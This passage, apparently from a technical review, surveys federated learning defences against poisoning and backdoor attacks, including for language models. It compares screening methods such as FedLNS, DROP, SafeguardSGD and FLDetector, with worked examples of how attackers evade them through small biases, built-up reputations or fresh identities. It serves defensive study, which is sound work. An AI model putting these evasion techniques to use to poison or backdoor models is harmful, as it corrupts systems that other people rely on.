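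A proof is 128 bytes long, and a client can verify it in three milliseconds. The server needs 33 seconds to produce one for a small image network and 100 seconds for a larger one, so running both stages in each of 100 rounds would add between 55 minutes and nearly three hours. These times apply to the version that examines a single layer. Attackers receive the global model and could adapt to it, so Han and colleagues offer a second version that builds its reference from the current round's models and uses all their parameters. Its proofs would be just as short, but the server would need much longer to produce them. In both versions, the proof shows only that the server applied the filter correctly, so the server can produce a valid proof even when the filter removes an honest client.

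### How well CustodianFL is tested

CustodianFL kept accuracy close to that of an attack-free run in most of the reported comparisons, with 10 to 100 clients and up to 40% attackers. Accuracy also stayed high in two series of experiments that varied the timing of the attacks. In one, the attackers were active in 10, 40, 70 or all 100 rounds. In the other, attackers who adapted to the defence attacked in 40 randomly chosen rounds out of 100. None of the 13 experiments was designed to change which clients are malicious during training, so they provide little evidence about a federation where new attackers keep appearing.

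The backdoor results are harder to interpret because Han and colleagues report the model's ordinary test accuracy, which a successful backdoor leaves almost unchanged, but not attack success rates. They also raised λ to 2 in these tests to get what they call a tighter boundary, although a higher λ removes fewer clients.

### FedLNS: screening language models

A large language model has so many parameters that comparing complete updates is expensive, and honest updates differ in countless irrelevant ways. Li, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FedLNS*, compare only the normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through the network and contain a small share of its parameters. The server works as follows:

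1. It computes how much each participant changed the normalisation parameters. This list of changes is the client's signature.
2. It stores the signature in a bank that holds the latest one from every client seen so far.
3. For each parameter, it finds the median and MAD across the bank and standardises the participants' signatures with them. A client's score is the median size of its standardised changes.
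4. It tests whether one or two bell-shaped clusters describe the participants' signatures better, with a penalty for the extra complexity of two. If one is enough, everybody stays. Otherwise it keeps the cluster with the lower median score.

The server therefore needs neither a threshold nor an estimate of the number of attackers. (The option of keeping everybody made little difference in practice, since always splitting the participants in two gave nearly identical results.)

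In the experiments, 80 of 200 clients were malicious and trained the model to predict random words. The table compares each FedLNS result with the best result from six other methods. It gives perplexity, which is roughly the number of likely candidates the model has for each word or word piece, so lower is better.

| Model and text | Similar clients: best other | Similar clients: FedLNS | Heterogeneous clients: best other | Heterogeneous clients: FedLNS |
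|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, WikiText | 1,450 | 1,282 | 1,580 | 1,287 |
| BERT-style, Tiny Shakespeare | 726 | 698 | 732 | 658 |
| LLaMA-style, Stack Overflow | 229 | 217 | 233 | 220 |

These are weak language models, trained from scratch, but the comparison with attack-free training is informative. With similar clients, FedLNS brought the GPT-style model to a perplexity of 1,247 without attackers, so making 40% of clients malicious raised perplexity by less than 3%, compared with 28% under plain averaging. However, the attack was blatant, because the malicious clients replaced every target word. Li and colleagues do not address attackers who imitate honest signatures or return under new identities.

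The bank probably also helps in rounds where attackers make up at least half the participants. The server drew 20 of the 200 clients per round, and nearly a quarter of such draws have that many attackers. A method that compares only the current participants can then mistake the attackers for the normal group. FedLNS compares each participant with the bank, where attackers make up only about 40%. It starts updating the model only once the bank covers 100 clients, which takes about seven rounds. Waiting for 150 clients instead of starting at once lowered perplexity over the first ten active rounds by 11% for the GPT-style model and 75% for the LLaMA-style one.

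### The error that screening introduces

Removing clients changes what the model learns, even if every removed client is malicious. Li and colleagues define the screening error as the gap between the direction in which the remaining updates push the model on average and the direction that would suit all honest clients. They prove that its size is at most

$$(1-a)\,\chi + 2Ga + \rho$$

Here *a* is the share of the total weight that malicious clients still hold after screening, and *G* is a constant that limits the size of contributions. The term χ measures how poorly the remaining honest clients represent all honest clients, and ρ measures how far local training drifts from the global model.

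The bound shows when a filter does more good than harm. With *G* = 1 and drift ignored, if attackers hold 40% of the weight and the server keeps every client, χ is zero and the bound is 0.8. A filter that removes all the attackers, but also enough honest clients with rare data to raise χ to 0.3, lowers the bound to 0.3. If attackers held only 5% of the weight, the bound without a filter would be 0.1, and the same filter would triple it.

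With a constant step size, the theorem guarantees only that the model reaches a region around a good solution, and more training doesn't remove the remaining error. The size of the region depends on the average screening error, which the theorem takes as given without showing that FedLNS keeps it small.

### When a sample holds more attackers than the federation

Random sampling sometimes leaves a round without an honest majority. If the server draws *k* clients from *N*, of whom *f* are malicious, the probability that at least half of the participants are malicious is

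$$P = \frac{1}{\binom{N}{k}} \sum_{i \ge k/2} \binom{N-f}{k-i}\binom{f}{i}$$

Each term of the sum counts the samples with exactly *i* attackers, and the factor in front divides by the number of all possible samples. Over *W* independent rounds, the probability that this happens at least once is $1-(1-P)^W$, which approaches 1 as training goes on. Maric and Abbas give a more general form of the formula, in which the number of participants varies and the rule may tolerate a share of attackers other than one half. For a quick estimate, they use a binomial probability instead, which treats every draw as independent with the same chance *f*/*N* of picking an attacker.

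The table shows both versions for the earlier example of 20 attackers among 100 clients, with ten clients drawn per round. It then shows how the results change depending on which ten clients the server bans.

| Federation | Exact, one round | Exact, 100 rounds | Binomial, one round | Binomial, 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 attackers among 100 | 2.5% | 92% | 3.3% | 96% |
| Ten attackers banned | 0.11% | 11% | 0.26% | 23% |
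| Ten honest clients banned | 4.0% | 98% | 5.0% | 99% |

Finding only half of the attackers makes a bad draw more than 20 times rarer, so even a detector with mediocre recall makes later per-round screening much safer. Banning honest clients makes bad draws more likely, because it raises the attackers' share of the remaining clients. The binomial figures here are too high because they ignore that each attacker drawn leaves fewer to draw. Maric and Abbas prefer the exact formula for small federations.

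Very small rounds are a particular risk when clients come and go, as satellites do. Maric and Abbas simulated 200 clients, 15% of them malicious, and counted rounds in which attackers made up a third or more of the participants. When each client was available only 2% of the time, so that about four took part in a round, attackers reached that share in over 21% of rounds. If availability is so low that only one client takes part, the figure is 15%, the chance that this client is malicious.

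The formula also assumes that attackers take part no more often than honest clients. If the 20 attackers were available four times as often as the 80 honest clients, they would make up about half of the participants in an average round.

### From a broken condition to a damaged model

*Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) points out that when attackers are the majority in a round, a server that uses only that round's updates cannot reliably tell who is honest. If six clients send one kind of update and four send another, the server receives the same ten updates whether the six are attackers or the four are, so no scoring rule applied to those updates alone can distinguish the two cases.

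Even so, breaking this condition in some rounds does not necessarily ruin the model. Maric and Abbas trained a model in simulation using the coordinate-wise median while attackers reversed the sign of their updates. With 30% of the 200 clients available, the squared error fell below 0.001. With only 3% available, attackers made up half or more of the participants in about 5% of rounds, and the error levelled off near 0.01, leaving the model clearly worse but still usable.

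*Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* (Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of the opposite outcome. The server trained a simple classifier with 15 honest clients and five malicious ones, drawing four clients per round. The attackers behaved honestly unless they were in the majority, when they pulled the model back to its starting point. A majority requires at least three attackers, which happens in only about 3% of rounds. Yet the model never got away from its starting point, even though the server used a median-based rule and every client had the same data.

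The two experiments differ in more than the attack, but together they show that the frequency of bad rounds is a poor guide to the damage. An attack with no limit on its size can undo all earlier progress in a single round. The server can make such rounds rarer or limit the damage one round can do.

### Drawing enough clients

Larger samples resemble the federation more closely. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, calculate how many clients the server has to draw to keep attackers in the minority throughout *T* rounds with probability *p*. With β as the attackers' share of the federation, a sufficient number is

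$$\hat{n} = \left\lceil \frac{\ln\left(4T/(1-p)\right)}{D} \right\rceil + 2, \qquad D = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1}{4\beta(1-\beta)}$$

*D* measures how far the attackers' share is from one half. As β approaches one half, *D* approaches zero and the required sample grows until it includes the whole federation. The number of rounds matters much less because it appears only inside a logarithm.

With 20 attackers among 100 clients, the formula gives a sample of 50 clients per round, instead of ten, for 99% certainty over 100 rounds. After the server bans ten of the attackers, it gives 25. The formula is conservative. In the first case, an exact count shows that 25 clients would be enough, and 20 attackers could never make up half of a sample of 41 or more.

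Drawing more clients also reduces the lasting error that attackers cause in rounds where they are a minority. With a rule such as the trimmed mean, that error is at most proportional to

$$\frac{\hat{b}}{\hat{n}}\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \zeta^2\right)$$

where $\hat{b}$ is the number of attackers the server prepares for in a sample of $\hat{n}$, σ² is the noise in local training, *K* is the number of local training steps and ζ² measures how much the honest clients' data differ. A small sample needs a large safety margin, so $\hat{b}/\hat{n}$ has to be well above the attackers' true share. The margin shrinks as the sample grows, but the ratio can't fall below the true share, and further clients eventually stop helping much. With 1,000 clients, 20% of them malicious, and 500 rounds, the formulas require 57 clients per round for convergence and put the point of diminishing returns at 186.

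Allouah and colleagues also found a threshold in experiments. With 30 attackers among 150 clients and a strong robust rule, training on handwritten characters failed when the server drew fewer than 30 clients. In a second experiment with 15 attackers, they used their formula to choose samples of 26 and 29 clients.

A server can't select clients who are offline. Maric and Abbas tried skipping every round with fewer than eight participants. This removed the spikes in the error, but because only six clients were available on average, it also discarded about three quarters of the rounds and slowed training accordingly. Saving the updates until eight had arrived restored most of the speed. In a real federation, some of the saved updates would come from an older version of the model.

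### Limiting what one bad round can do

Malinovsky and colleagues accept that attackers will sometimes be in the majority and limit how far they can push the model. In most rounds, clients send only the change in their proposed direction since the last round. The server shortens any change that is longer than a limit λ:

$$\text{clip}_\lambda(x) = \min\left\{1, \frac{\lambda}{\lVert x\rVert}\right\} x$$

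Suppose the model has one parameter, the last direction was +0.3 and the limit is 0.1. Attackers who want to turn the direction into −3.0 send a change of −3.3. The server clips this to −0.1, so the new direction is +0.2 even if every participant is malicious. The limit is proportional to the model's last step, so it shrinks as the steps get smaller during training. In the experiment with the 15 honest and five malicious clients, clipping was enough for the model to reach the correct solution.

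The method still needs an honest majority in occasional rounds, when the server draws a larger group of clients and uses their full gradients, computed exactly from all their data, without clipping. An honest majority is guaranteed if the group is more than twice as large as the number of attackers, so 20 attackers would require at least 41 clients.

*Delayed Momentum Aggregation* criticizes both theoretical solutions because large samples require a lot of communication, and full gradients or very large batches of data are inefficient for deep networks. Malinovsky and colleagues accept the second criticism and use a simpler version of clipping for neural networks, for which they have no proof. In tests on handwritten digits with five attackers among 20 clients, this version matched or beat the unclipped methods, none of which withstood the attack that pulls the model back.

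### DROP: penalty points for suspicious rounds

In every round of *DROP* (Syros, Suri et al., 2025), the server sorts the updates into two clusters and treats the smaller one as suspicious. It therefore suspects the honest clients when attackers outnumber them. With 40% attackers and 20 clients per round, the binomial approximation gives attackers a majority in about 13% of rounds. To compensate, the server uses information from earlier rounds in which honest clients were the majority.

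To correct for this, the server keeps a penalty score for each client. The score goes up by *p* when the client lands in the suspicious cluster and down by *r* when it doesn't, but never below zero. The server leaves out any client whose score reaches a threshold, even if its current update looks fine, and may also ban it permanently. If an honest client lands in the suspicious cluster in 13% of its rounds, its score tends to fall as long as *r* is more than about 0.15 times *p*. Attackers land there much more often, so their scores rise.

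Once the scores have separated attackers from honest clients, a round with an attacker majority is mostly wasted. The server rejects the honest updates because they form the smaller cluster and the malicious updates because of their senders' scores, so there may be nothing left to average. The scores offer less protection early in training, before the attackers have accumulated points. Because the server always forms two clusters, it treats some clients as suspect in every round, even when there are no attackers.

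DROP has a further stage for backdoors too subtle for clustering to detect. The server generates artificial images, averages the accepted models' outputs on them, and trains a clean copy of the global model to reproduce those averages. This stage needs a small set of clean examples to start from, usually no larger than one client's dataset.

DROP reduced the average attack success rate to 1.9% across ten CIFAR-10 training configurations in which the attack succeeded 86% to 97% of the time without a defence. Each of the seven other defences tested failed in at least some configurations. Syros and colleagues report that stealthy attacks remain hard to stop when clients' data are heterogeneous.

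We can learn little about the penalty scores from that result, though, because they were designed for rounds in which attackers outnumber honest clients, and that could not happen here. The federation had 50 clients, ten of them malicious, and the server drew 25 per round, so every round had at least 15 honest clients and at most ten attackers.

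## What does a server gain by remembering earlier rounds?

DROP's penalty scores and FedLNS's bank of signatures both carry information from one round to the next. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that a defence needs some memory of this kind. If the server judges each round without using earlier ones, attackers can permanently keep the model from reaching the best solution, even if they are always a minority and all honest clients draw their data from the same distribution.

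The proof concerns gradients. A gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and training moves the model the opposite way. Clients compute gradients on small random batches of their data, so even honest gradients are noisy, and attackers can send harmful ones that look like ordinary noise.

### Why it matters who sent what

Two hypothetical federations, each with 100 clients, train models with one parameter. In the first, every client is honest. Each client's gradient is 1 in a tenth of the rounds, at random, and 0 in the rest, so the true average is 0.1. In the second, 80 honest clients always send 0, so the true average is 0. The other 20 clients are attackers who send just enough 1s to make each round look like a round in the first federation. Twenty attackers are enough because the first federation produces more than 20 ones in fewer than one round in a thousand.

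Both servers receive about ten 1s and ninety 0s per round. From any single round, neither can determine whether the right answer is 0.1 or 0. A server that keeps a tally of each client's 1s can determine this after 100 rounds, because in the first federation every client has sent about ten 1s, while in the second, 80 clients have sent none and the other 20 have sent about 50 each.

Karimireddy and colleagues state the result for every method whose output would stay the same if someone shuffled the senders' names in each round. This includes all memoryless rules, such as the median, the trimmed mean and Krum. For any such method there is a training problem on which the expected error after *t* rounds is at least proportional to

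$$\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

where δ is the attackers' share of the clients, σ² is the variance of honest gradients and μ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best solution. The number of rounds doesn't appear, so longer training doesn't remove the error. The proof does need enough attackers to imitate the noise in every round, at least 4(1 + ln *t*) of them, or about 32 for 1,000 rounds. A federation with a handful of attackers falls outside the theorem.

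### How a small bias adds up

The variance attack exploits this weakness. Suppose honest gradients are normally distributed around the true value with a standard deviation of 1, and every attacker sends a value 0.3 below the true one. That value isn't suspicious, because an honest client sends one at least as low in 38% of rounds. If 20 of 100 clients are attackers, they lower the average by 0.06.

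Noise from honest clients changes direction from round to round and mostly cancels, but the shift always points the same way. The model drifts until the true gradient is large enough to offset the shift, and then stays there. If the loss surface is nearly flat, that point is far from the best solution, so the error in the theorem grows as μ shrinks.

Adding up each client's gradients over many rounds exposes the attackers. After *t* rounds, an honest client's sum typically differs from the true sum by √*t*, and an attacker's differs by 0.3*t*.

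| Rounds | Honest client's typical deviation | Attacker's deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 25 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 30 |
| 400 | 20 | 120 |

After 100 rounds the attacker is three standard deviations out, and after 400 rounds it is six.

### Worker momentum: the clients do the averaging

The server doesn't have to keep these sums itself. In worker momentum, the remedy that Karimireddy and colleagues propose, each client sends a running average of its own gradients:

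$$m_t = (1-\beta)\,g_t + \beta\, m_{t-1}$$

With β = 0.9, the average covers roughly the last ten gradients, and the standard deviation among honest clients falls from 1 to 0.23. With β = 0.99 it falls to 0.07, so an attacker who keeps sending values 0.3 too low is more than four standard deviations from the honest mean. The server can then apply an ordinary robust rule to the averages. Attackers can still send anything instead of a true average, but the honest clients' averages are so close together that only a very small bias goes unnoticed.

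Karimireddy and colleagues pair momentum with a rule called centred clipping. The server takes the difference between each client's submission and the previous round's combined result, clips it to a maximum length τ, and adds the average of the clipped differences to that previous result. With *n* clients, no single client can move the result by more than τ/*n*. The server only has to remember one vector, and Karimireddy and colleagues describe the rule as compatible with secure aggregation.

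With a suitable robust rule, the error now shrinks as training goes on. The squared size of the true gradient, averaged over *T* rounds, is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac{1}{n}+\delta\right)}$$

With ten attackers among 100 clients, the term in brackets is 0.11 instead of 0.01, so reaching the same bound takes about 11 times as many rounds as without attackers. In the original experiments, 25 clients trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, with five attackers in most tests and 11 in one. Momentum generally improved all five combining rules. Centred clipping with momentum nearly matched training without attacks, even against attacks designed to hide in the noise.

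The guarantee assumes that honest clients share one data distribution and that the same clients are Byzantine throughout. If different clients could be Byzantine in each round, a client's past behavior would be no guide to its current behavior, and the impossibility result would apply to every algorithm. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance, so that attackers can't keep returning under new names. Momentum also suits clients that take part often, because a phone that joins a few rounds a day would average only a handful of gradients, some computed for a much older model.

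### SafeguardSGD: banning clients whose sums drift

Worker momentum limits attackers without identifying them. Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, used the sums to ban them. In their algorithm, SafeguardSGD, all remaining clients take part in every round, and the server works as follows:

1. It adds each client's gradient, divided by the number of remaining clients, to two running sums for that client. One covers a short window of rounds and the other a long one, and each starts again from zero when its window ends.
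2. For each window, it looks for a reference client, one whose sum lies within a distance *D* of the sums of more than half of all clients. This client plays the part of the median.
3. It bans every client whose sum lies more than 2*D* from the reference client's in either window.
4. It moves the model by the average of the round's gradients. A new ban takes effect in the next round.

The limit of 2*D* protects honest clients. Suppose every honest sum is within a distance *r* of the true sum. Two honest sums are then at most 2*r* apart, so the server sets *D* to 2*r*, and every honest client qualifies as the reference because honest clients are the majority. An attacker can qualify only if its sum is within 2*r* of the sums of more than half of all clients, at least one of whom must be honest. Its sum is then within 3*r* of the true sum, and therefore within 4*r* of every honest sum, which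 equals the limit of 2*D*.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SafeguardSGD never bans an honest client. Attackers can stay in as long as their sums remain within the limit, but this also caps the bias they can build up. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of rounds needed to reach a point where the gradient is small is proportional to

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{1}{m}$$

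with α as the attackers' share and *m* as the number of clients. Ten attackers among 100 clients therefore double the number of rounds, compared with a factor of 11 for momentum.

SafeguardSGD's better figure depends on a stronger assumption. Its main proof requires every honest gradient to stay within a fixed distance of the true one, whereas Karimireddy and colleagues require only that the variance of honest gradients be limited. They object that the fixed limit excludes even normally distributed noise. Allen-Zhu and colleagues say that SafeguardSGD's result also holds, up to logarithmic factors, if large deviations are exponentially rare.

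The proof's constants are also very conservative. With 100 clients and a 99% guarantee, an attacker who deviated by the full permitted distance in the same direction every round could stay for nearly 5,000 rounds. Allen-Zhu and colleagues instead chose the limits for their experiments with an automated procedure, which requires a trial run on a client known to be honest.

The most restrictive assumption for federated learning is that all honest clients estimate the same gradient. An honest client with unusual data differs from the others in roughly the same direction every round, so its sum drifts in proportion to the number of rounds, *t*, just as an attacker's does. A longer record makes that client look more suspicious, and SafeguardSGD would eventually ban it.

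### What SafeguardSGD caught

ByzantineSGD, a 2018 algorithm by Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li, introduced the idea of banning clients based on their accumulated gradients. Its guarantee covers only convex problems, where every local minimum of the loss is also a global minimum. Training a neural network is generally not a convex problem, and when Allen-Zhu and colleagues used ByzantineSGD to train one, a simple attack made it ban most of the honest clients, diverge or settle on a very poor model.

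In the tests of SafeguardSGD, ten clients, four of them malicious, trained an image classifier for 140 passes over CIFAR-10. The short window lasted one pass and the long window six. The table compares SafeguardSGD's accuracy with the best result from four defences that keep no record of clients: the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median, Krum and Zeno, which ranks gradients by their effect on the loss. Training on the honest clients alone gave 91.7% accuracy.

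| Attack | SafeguardSGD | Best of the four others | Attackers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small shared bias (variance attack) | 91.8% | 33.4% | All four |
| Reversed gradients | 92.1% | 59.7% | All four |
| Wrong labels | 92.4% | 91.7% | None |
| Outdated gradients | 91.4% | 77.3% | None |
| Tailored to SafeguardSGD, milder | 89.3% | 74.5% | None |
| Tailored to SafeguardSGD, stronger | 92.1% | 33.4% | None to four, depending on the run |

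The variance attack, which used the same shift of 0.3 standard deviations as the example above, defeated every defence that kept no record of earlier rounds. SafeguardSGD caught none of the clients with wrong labels or outdated gradients, but they hardly reduced accuracy, so banning them would have gained little. The milder tailored attack harmed SafeguardSGD most because it stayed within the limits. It lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 60%, compared with 68% under the two attacks whose clients SafeguardSGD caught.

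Allen-Zhu and colleagues also describe a version with temporary bans. The server readmits every client at the end of each long window and restarts its sums. The guarantee still holds because the proof uses only what happens within the current window. A client that breaks down for ten passes and then recovers can contribute its data again, and the method still works if honest and malicious clients swap identities between windows. Accuracy remained high in a test against the variance attack with a reset every six passes.

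Readmission also lets attackers back in until their sums exceed the limit again, which matters for clients that switch between honest and malicious behaviour. Karimireddy and colleagues criticise permanent removal as a high-risk decision and the resets as sensitive to the choice of window length.

### Adaptive Federated Averaging: a record of verdicts

SafeguardSGD stores two sums per client, each as long as the model, or 200 million numbers for 100 clients and a million-parameter model. Adaptive Federated Averaging, which Muñoz-González, Co and Lupu (2019) introduced in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning through Adaptive Model Averaging*, needs only 200 numbers for the same 100 clients. It screens every round and stores two counts per client, one of rounds passed and one of rounds failed.

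The screening starts with a weighted average of the clients' models. The server measures each model's cosine similarity to this average and finds the mean, median and standard deviation of the similarities. If the mean is below the median, the outliers are probably on the low side, so the server discards models whose similarity is more than two standard deviations below the median. Otherwise it discards those more than two standard deviations above. An unusually high similarity can come from a client whose values are so large that they dominate the average. The server then repeats the procedure with the remaining models, raising the limit by half a standard deviation each time, until it has nothing more to discard.

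Because the server measures from the median, the limit can catch three matching outliers among ten clients. They are 2.2 standard deviations from the median but only 1.5 from the mean.

The server's record of each client is a Beta distribution, which describes how likely different values are for the share of the client's updates that are good. One of the distribution's two parameters goes up by one with every good verdict, and the other with every bad one. Their starting values, the prior, determine how much evidence it takes to change the server's estimate. The server permanently blocks a client once the probability that its share of good updates is one half or less exceeds 0.95.

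Take a new client with a prior of 2 and 2 that fails the screening every time:

| Bad verdicts in a row | Parameters | Estimated share of good updates | Probability that the share is at most one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 and 2 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 2 and 3 | 0.40 | 0.688 |
| 2 | 2 and 4 | 0.33 | 0.813 |
| 3 | 2 and 5 | 0.29 | 0.891 |
| 4 | 2 and 6 | 0.25 | 0.938 |
| 5 | 2 and 7 | 0.22 | 0.965 |

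The server blocks the client after the fifth bad verdict. The last column can be checked with coin tosses, because for whole-number parameters *a* and *b*, the probability equals the chance of at least *a* heads in *a* + *b* − 1 tosses of a fair coin. After five bad verdicts, this is the chance of at least two heads in eight tosses, which is 1 − 9/256.

The server also multiplies each client's weight in the average by the estimated share in the third column, so a client with a poor record loses influence before the server blocks it. A larger prior makes the server slower to block anyone, which protects honest clients from a run of bad luck but lets attackers participate for longer.

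Muñoz-González and colleagues used a prior of 3 and 3 in their experiments and report that blocking takes at least five rounds. By their formula, five bad verdicts give a probability of only 0.945, so blocking should take six. The researchers divided the data equally among all clients, 30% of which were bad. Every client took part in each round until it was blocked. The table gives the share of bad clients that the server blocked and the average number of rounds it needed to block them.

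| Bad clients' behaviour | MNIST, 10 clients | CIFAR-10, 10 clients | CIFAR-10, 100 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large random changes to the model | 100%, 5.0 rounds | 100%, 5.0 rounds | 100%, 5.0 rounds |
| All labels set to zero | 100%, 13.7 rounds | 90%, 8.0 rounds | 100%, 13.1 rounds |
| Noisy images | 100%, 5.0 rounds | 20%, 32.7 rounds | 2.7%, 84.1 rounds |

The server blocked every bad client in every test on MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST and a collection of spam emails. On CIFAR-10, it missed most of the clients with noisy images, but those clients did no measurable damage to the model. The blocking rates count only bad clients, so we can't tell from them how many honest clients the server blocked.

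The benefit to the model was sometimes large. When three of ten clients set all their MNIST labels to zero, the test error was 3.0% with Adaptive Federated Averaging, 8.5% with plain averaging, 11.6% with the coordinate-wise median and 79.0% with Multi-Krum. Bans also reduce traffic, since a server that blocks 30% of the clients after five of 100 rounds avoids 28.5% of all exchanges. With 100 honest clients, Adaptive Federated Averaging took 0.35 seconds per round to combine the models, compared with 3.68 for the median and 4.51 for Multi-Krum.

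But if the server stores verdicts instead of gradients, an attacker whose bias is too small for the screening to detect gets a good verdict every round, and its weight rises. The server can't detect the slow drift that SafeguardSGD's sums reveal, because it has discarded the gradients. Muñoz-González and colleagues acknowledge that subtler attacks could still get through.

### FLDetector: comparing a client with its own past

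SafeguardSGD and Adaptive Federated Averaging both compare clients with one another, which puts honest clients with unusual data at a disadvantage. *FLDetector* (2022) instead checks whether each client's updates are consistent with its earlier ones. If the server knows a client's last gradient and how the model has changed since, it can predict the next:

$$\hat{g}_t^k = g_{t-1}^k + \hat{H}_t\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

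The matrix $\hat{H}_t$ describes the curvature of the loss, or how fast the gradient changes as the model's parameters change. Computing it exactly would take far too much computation for a large model, so the server estimates it with L-BFGS, a standard method that infers curvature from how the combined gradient changed over recent rounds. The server uses the same estimate for every client.

Suppose the model has one parameter, which has just moved from 1.0 to 0.9, and the estimated curvature is 2. If an honest client last sent a gradient of 0.5, the server predicts that it will now send 0.5 + 2 × (−0.1) = 0.3. If the client sends 0.32, the prediction is off by 0.02. An attacker who reverses the same gradients sends −0.5 and then −0.3, but the server predicts −0.7 for the second, so the error is 0.4. An honest client with very unusual data might send 3.0 and then 2.8, which matches the prediction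 exactly even though both gradients are far from those of the other clients.

The server divides each client's prediction error by the total for all clients in that round, then averages the results over recent rounds to get the client's suspicion score. It then tests whether the scores form more than one cluster by comparing how tightly they group with how tightly randomly scattered numbers would. If there is only one cluster, training continues. Otherwise, the server splits the clients into two clusters and treats the one with the higher average score as malicious. It removes those clients and restarts training from scratch with the rest. A robust combining rule can deal with any attackers it missed.

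The shared estimate of curvature is a weak point. If the client with unusual data has a loss with curvature 5 instead of 2, its gradient falls from 3.0 to 2.5, and the prediction is off by 0.3, nearly as much as for the attacker. So heterogeneous data can make an honest client look inconsistent, even though the server compares it only with its own earlier gradients.

### How FLDetector fared in later tests

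In the original experiments, on three datasets, FLDetector detected attackers accurately. Two years later, *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reported that it often failed to detect them, and attributed the failures to heterogeneous data.

*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* tested FLDetector more widely in 2025, on five image datasets with 100 to 400 clients. Without attackers, its false positive rate ranged from 32% to 48% across the datasets (the 35% given earlier was for CIFAR-10). With 30% attackers and six kinds of attack, it classified between 69% and 100% of clients correctly, and 85% on average. For comparison, a detector that never flagged anyone would score 70%. FLDetector also scored 70% on STL-10 when some attackers tried to lower accuracy and others planted a backdoor.

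In the worst case, on CIFAR-10, the final model's accuracy was 54% with FLDetector and 83% with SafeFL, the rival method that the same paper introduces. But the comparison doesn't test FLDetector quite as designed, because the server ignored flagged clients for one round at a time, whereas the original method removes them and restarts training.

SafeFL also uses earlier rounds, but its server saves global models instead of information about the clients. It uses the global models from the first 25 or 30 rounds to create 100 artificial examples, adjusting them until training on them moves the model from one saved version to roughly where it stood 15 rounds later. In every round after that, the server measures each client's loss on these examples, groups the clients by their losses and keeps the largest group. This version of SafeFL classified 94% to 100% of clients correctly under attack and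 at least 98% without attackers.

The artificial examples are only as good as the models they come from, so the server has to keep attackers out while it collects those models. It does this by clustering the clients' models and using the largest cluster, which means SafeFL begins with a defence that doesn't remember earlier rounds.

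## What happens when an attacker first acts after the initial check?

A check at the start of training can only catch clients that are present and already misbehaving. It misses a malicious client that joins later, an honest client that an attacker takes over, and a banned client that returns under a new identity.

| Late attacker | One-time exclusion | Per-round screening | Bans based on a record |
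|---|---|---|---|
| New client | Misses it unless the server checks newcomers on entry | Judges it like any other participant | No record at first |
| Member under an attacker's control | Misses it, even with entry checks | Can reject its first harmful update | A good record may delay the ban |
| Banned client with a new identity | Misses it unless the server checks newcomers on entry | Judges it like any other participant | The bad record is lost |

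### New clients

Waffle classifies each client's data summary separately, so checking each newcomer takes only one more 16-number message. FedGT is harder to use this way because the server has to pool the newcomer with existing members and test the groups again.

Screening clients every round covers new attackers without an extra step. Al Mallah, Badu-Marfo and Farooq (2021), in *On the Initial Behavior Monitoring Issues in Federated Learning*, describe a filter called Sniper, which compares the distances between clients' models in every round. A filter that ran only at the beginning would miss attackers who start after a few honest rounds.

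Newcomers can still overwhelm the screening. *A Comprehensive Survey On Client Selections in Federated Learning* (2023) notes that an administrator must decide in advance how many clients Krum and Multi-Krum exclude, which wastes honest work when attackers are few. The number can also become too small if more attackers join. Suppose 20 fake clients join the earlier federation of 100, which already has 20 attackers. If the server draws ten clients per round, attackers make up at least half of the participants in about 20% of rounds, up from 2.5%.

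Fake clients may be cheap, and *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) assumes they cost one dollar each. In its tests of Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10, a federation of 1,000 clients reached 83.4% accuracy without an attack. When an attacker controlled one of those clients and added 428 fake ones, accuracy fell to 20.2%.

Defences that keep a record of each client have little information about a newcomer. In DROP, a newcomer has no penalty points, so the server trusts it fully. FLDetector predicts a client's gradient from its previous one, so it can't check the first. SafeguardSGD compares sums over a whole window, and an honest client that joins halfway through has a sum covering fewer rounds than the others. The server would have to leave it out of the comparison until the next window starts. FedLNS works better for newcomers because its bank describes the whole federation, so the server can compare a newcomer's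 first signature with those of all the clients it has seen.

### Members that turn malicious

When an attacker takes over an existing member, per-round screening is as likely to catch harmful updates from that member as from any other. But a reputation score can help the attacker.

With a prior of 2 and 2, Adaptive Federated Averaging blocks a new client after five bad verdicts in a row. If the client first earns 50 good verdicts, its parameters become 52 and 2, and the same formula takes 69 bad verdicts to block it. After 20 of those, the server still estimates that 70% of the client's updates are good. The server discards each update that gets a bad verdict, which limits the damage, but any harmful update that the screening misses enters the average with a high weight.

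The server can shorten the delay by using only recent evidence. If it counted each client's last 20 verdicts, 14 bad ones in a row would block the same member. Past misconduct would also stop counting sooner, which matters for clients that alternate between honest and harmful rounds.

The guarantees for worker momentum cover clients that turn malicious during training, as long as the assumed share of attackers includes every client that does so at any time. A Byzantine client may also send honest updates, so a client that an attacker takes over in round 300 can count as Byzantine from round 1 in the theory.

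One compromised member can also make fake clients more dangerous. Accuracy fell to 60.0% with 53 fake clients and to 50.2% with 52 fake clients and one compromised member in another comparison in *Fake or Compromised?*, which used 1,000 initial clients and 5% attackers. The compromised member probably gives the attacker real data and honest updates to base the fake ones on.

### New identities after a ban

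A ban applies to an identity, such as an account or a device key, and the person behind it may be able to get another. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that if no central authority vouches for identities, one participant can always present many of them, except under extreme and unrealistic assumptions about participants' resources and coordination.

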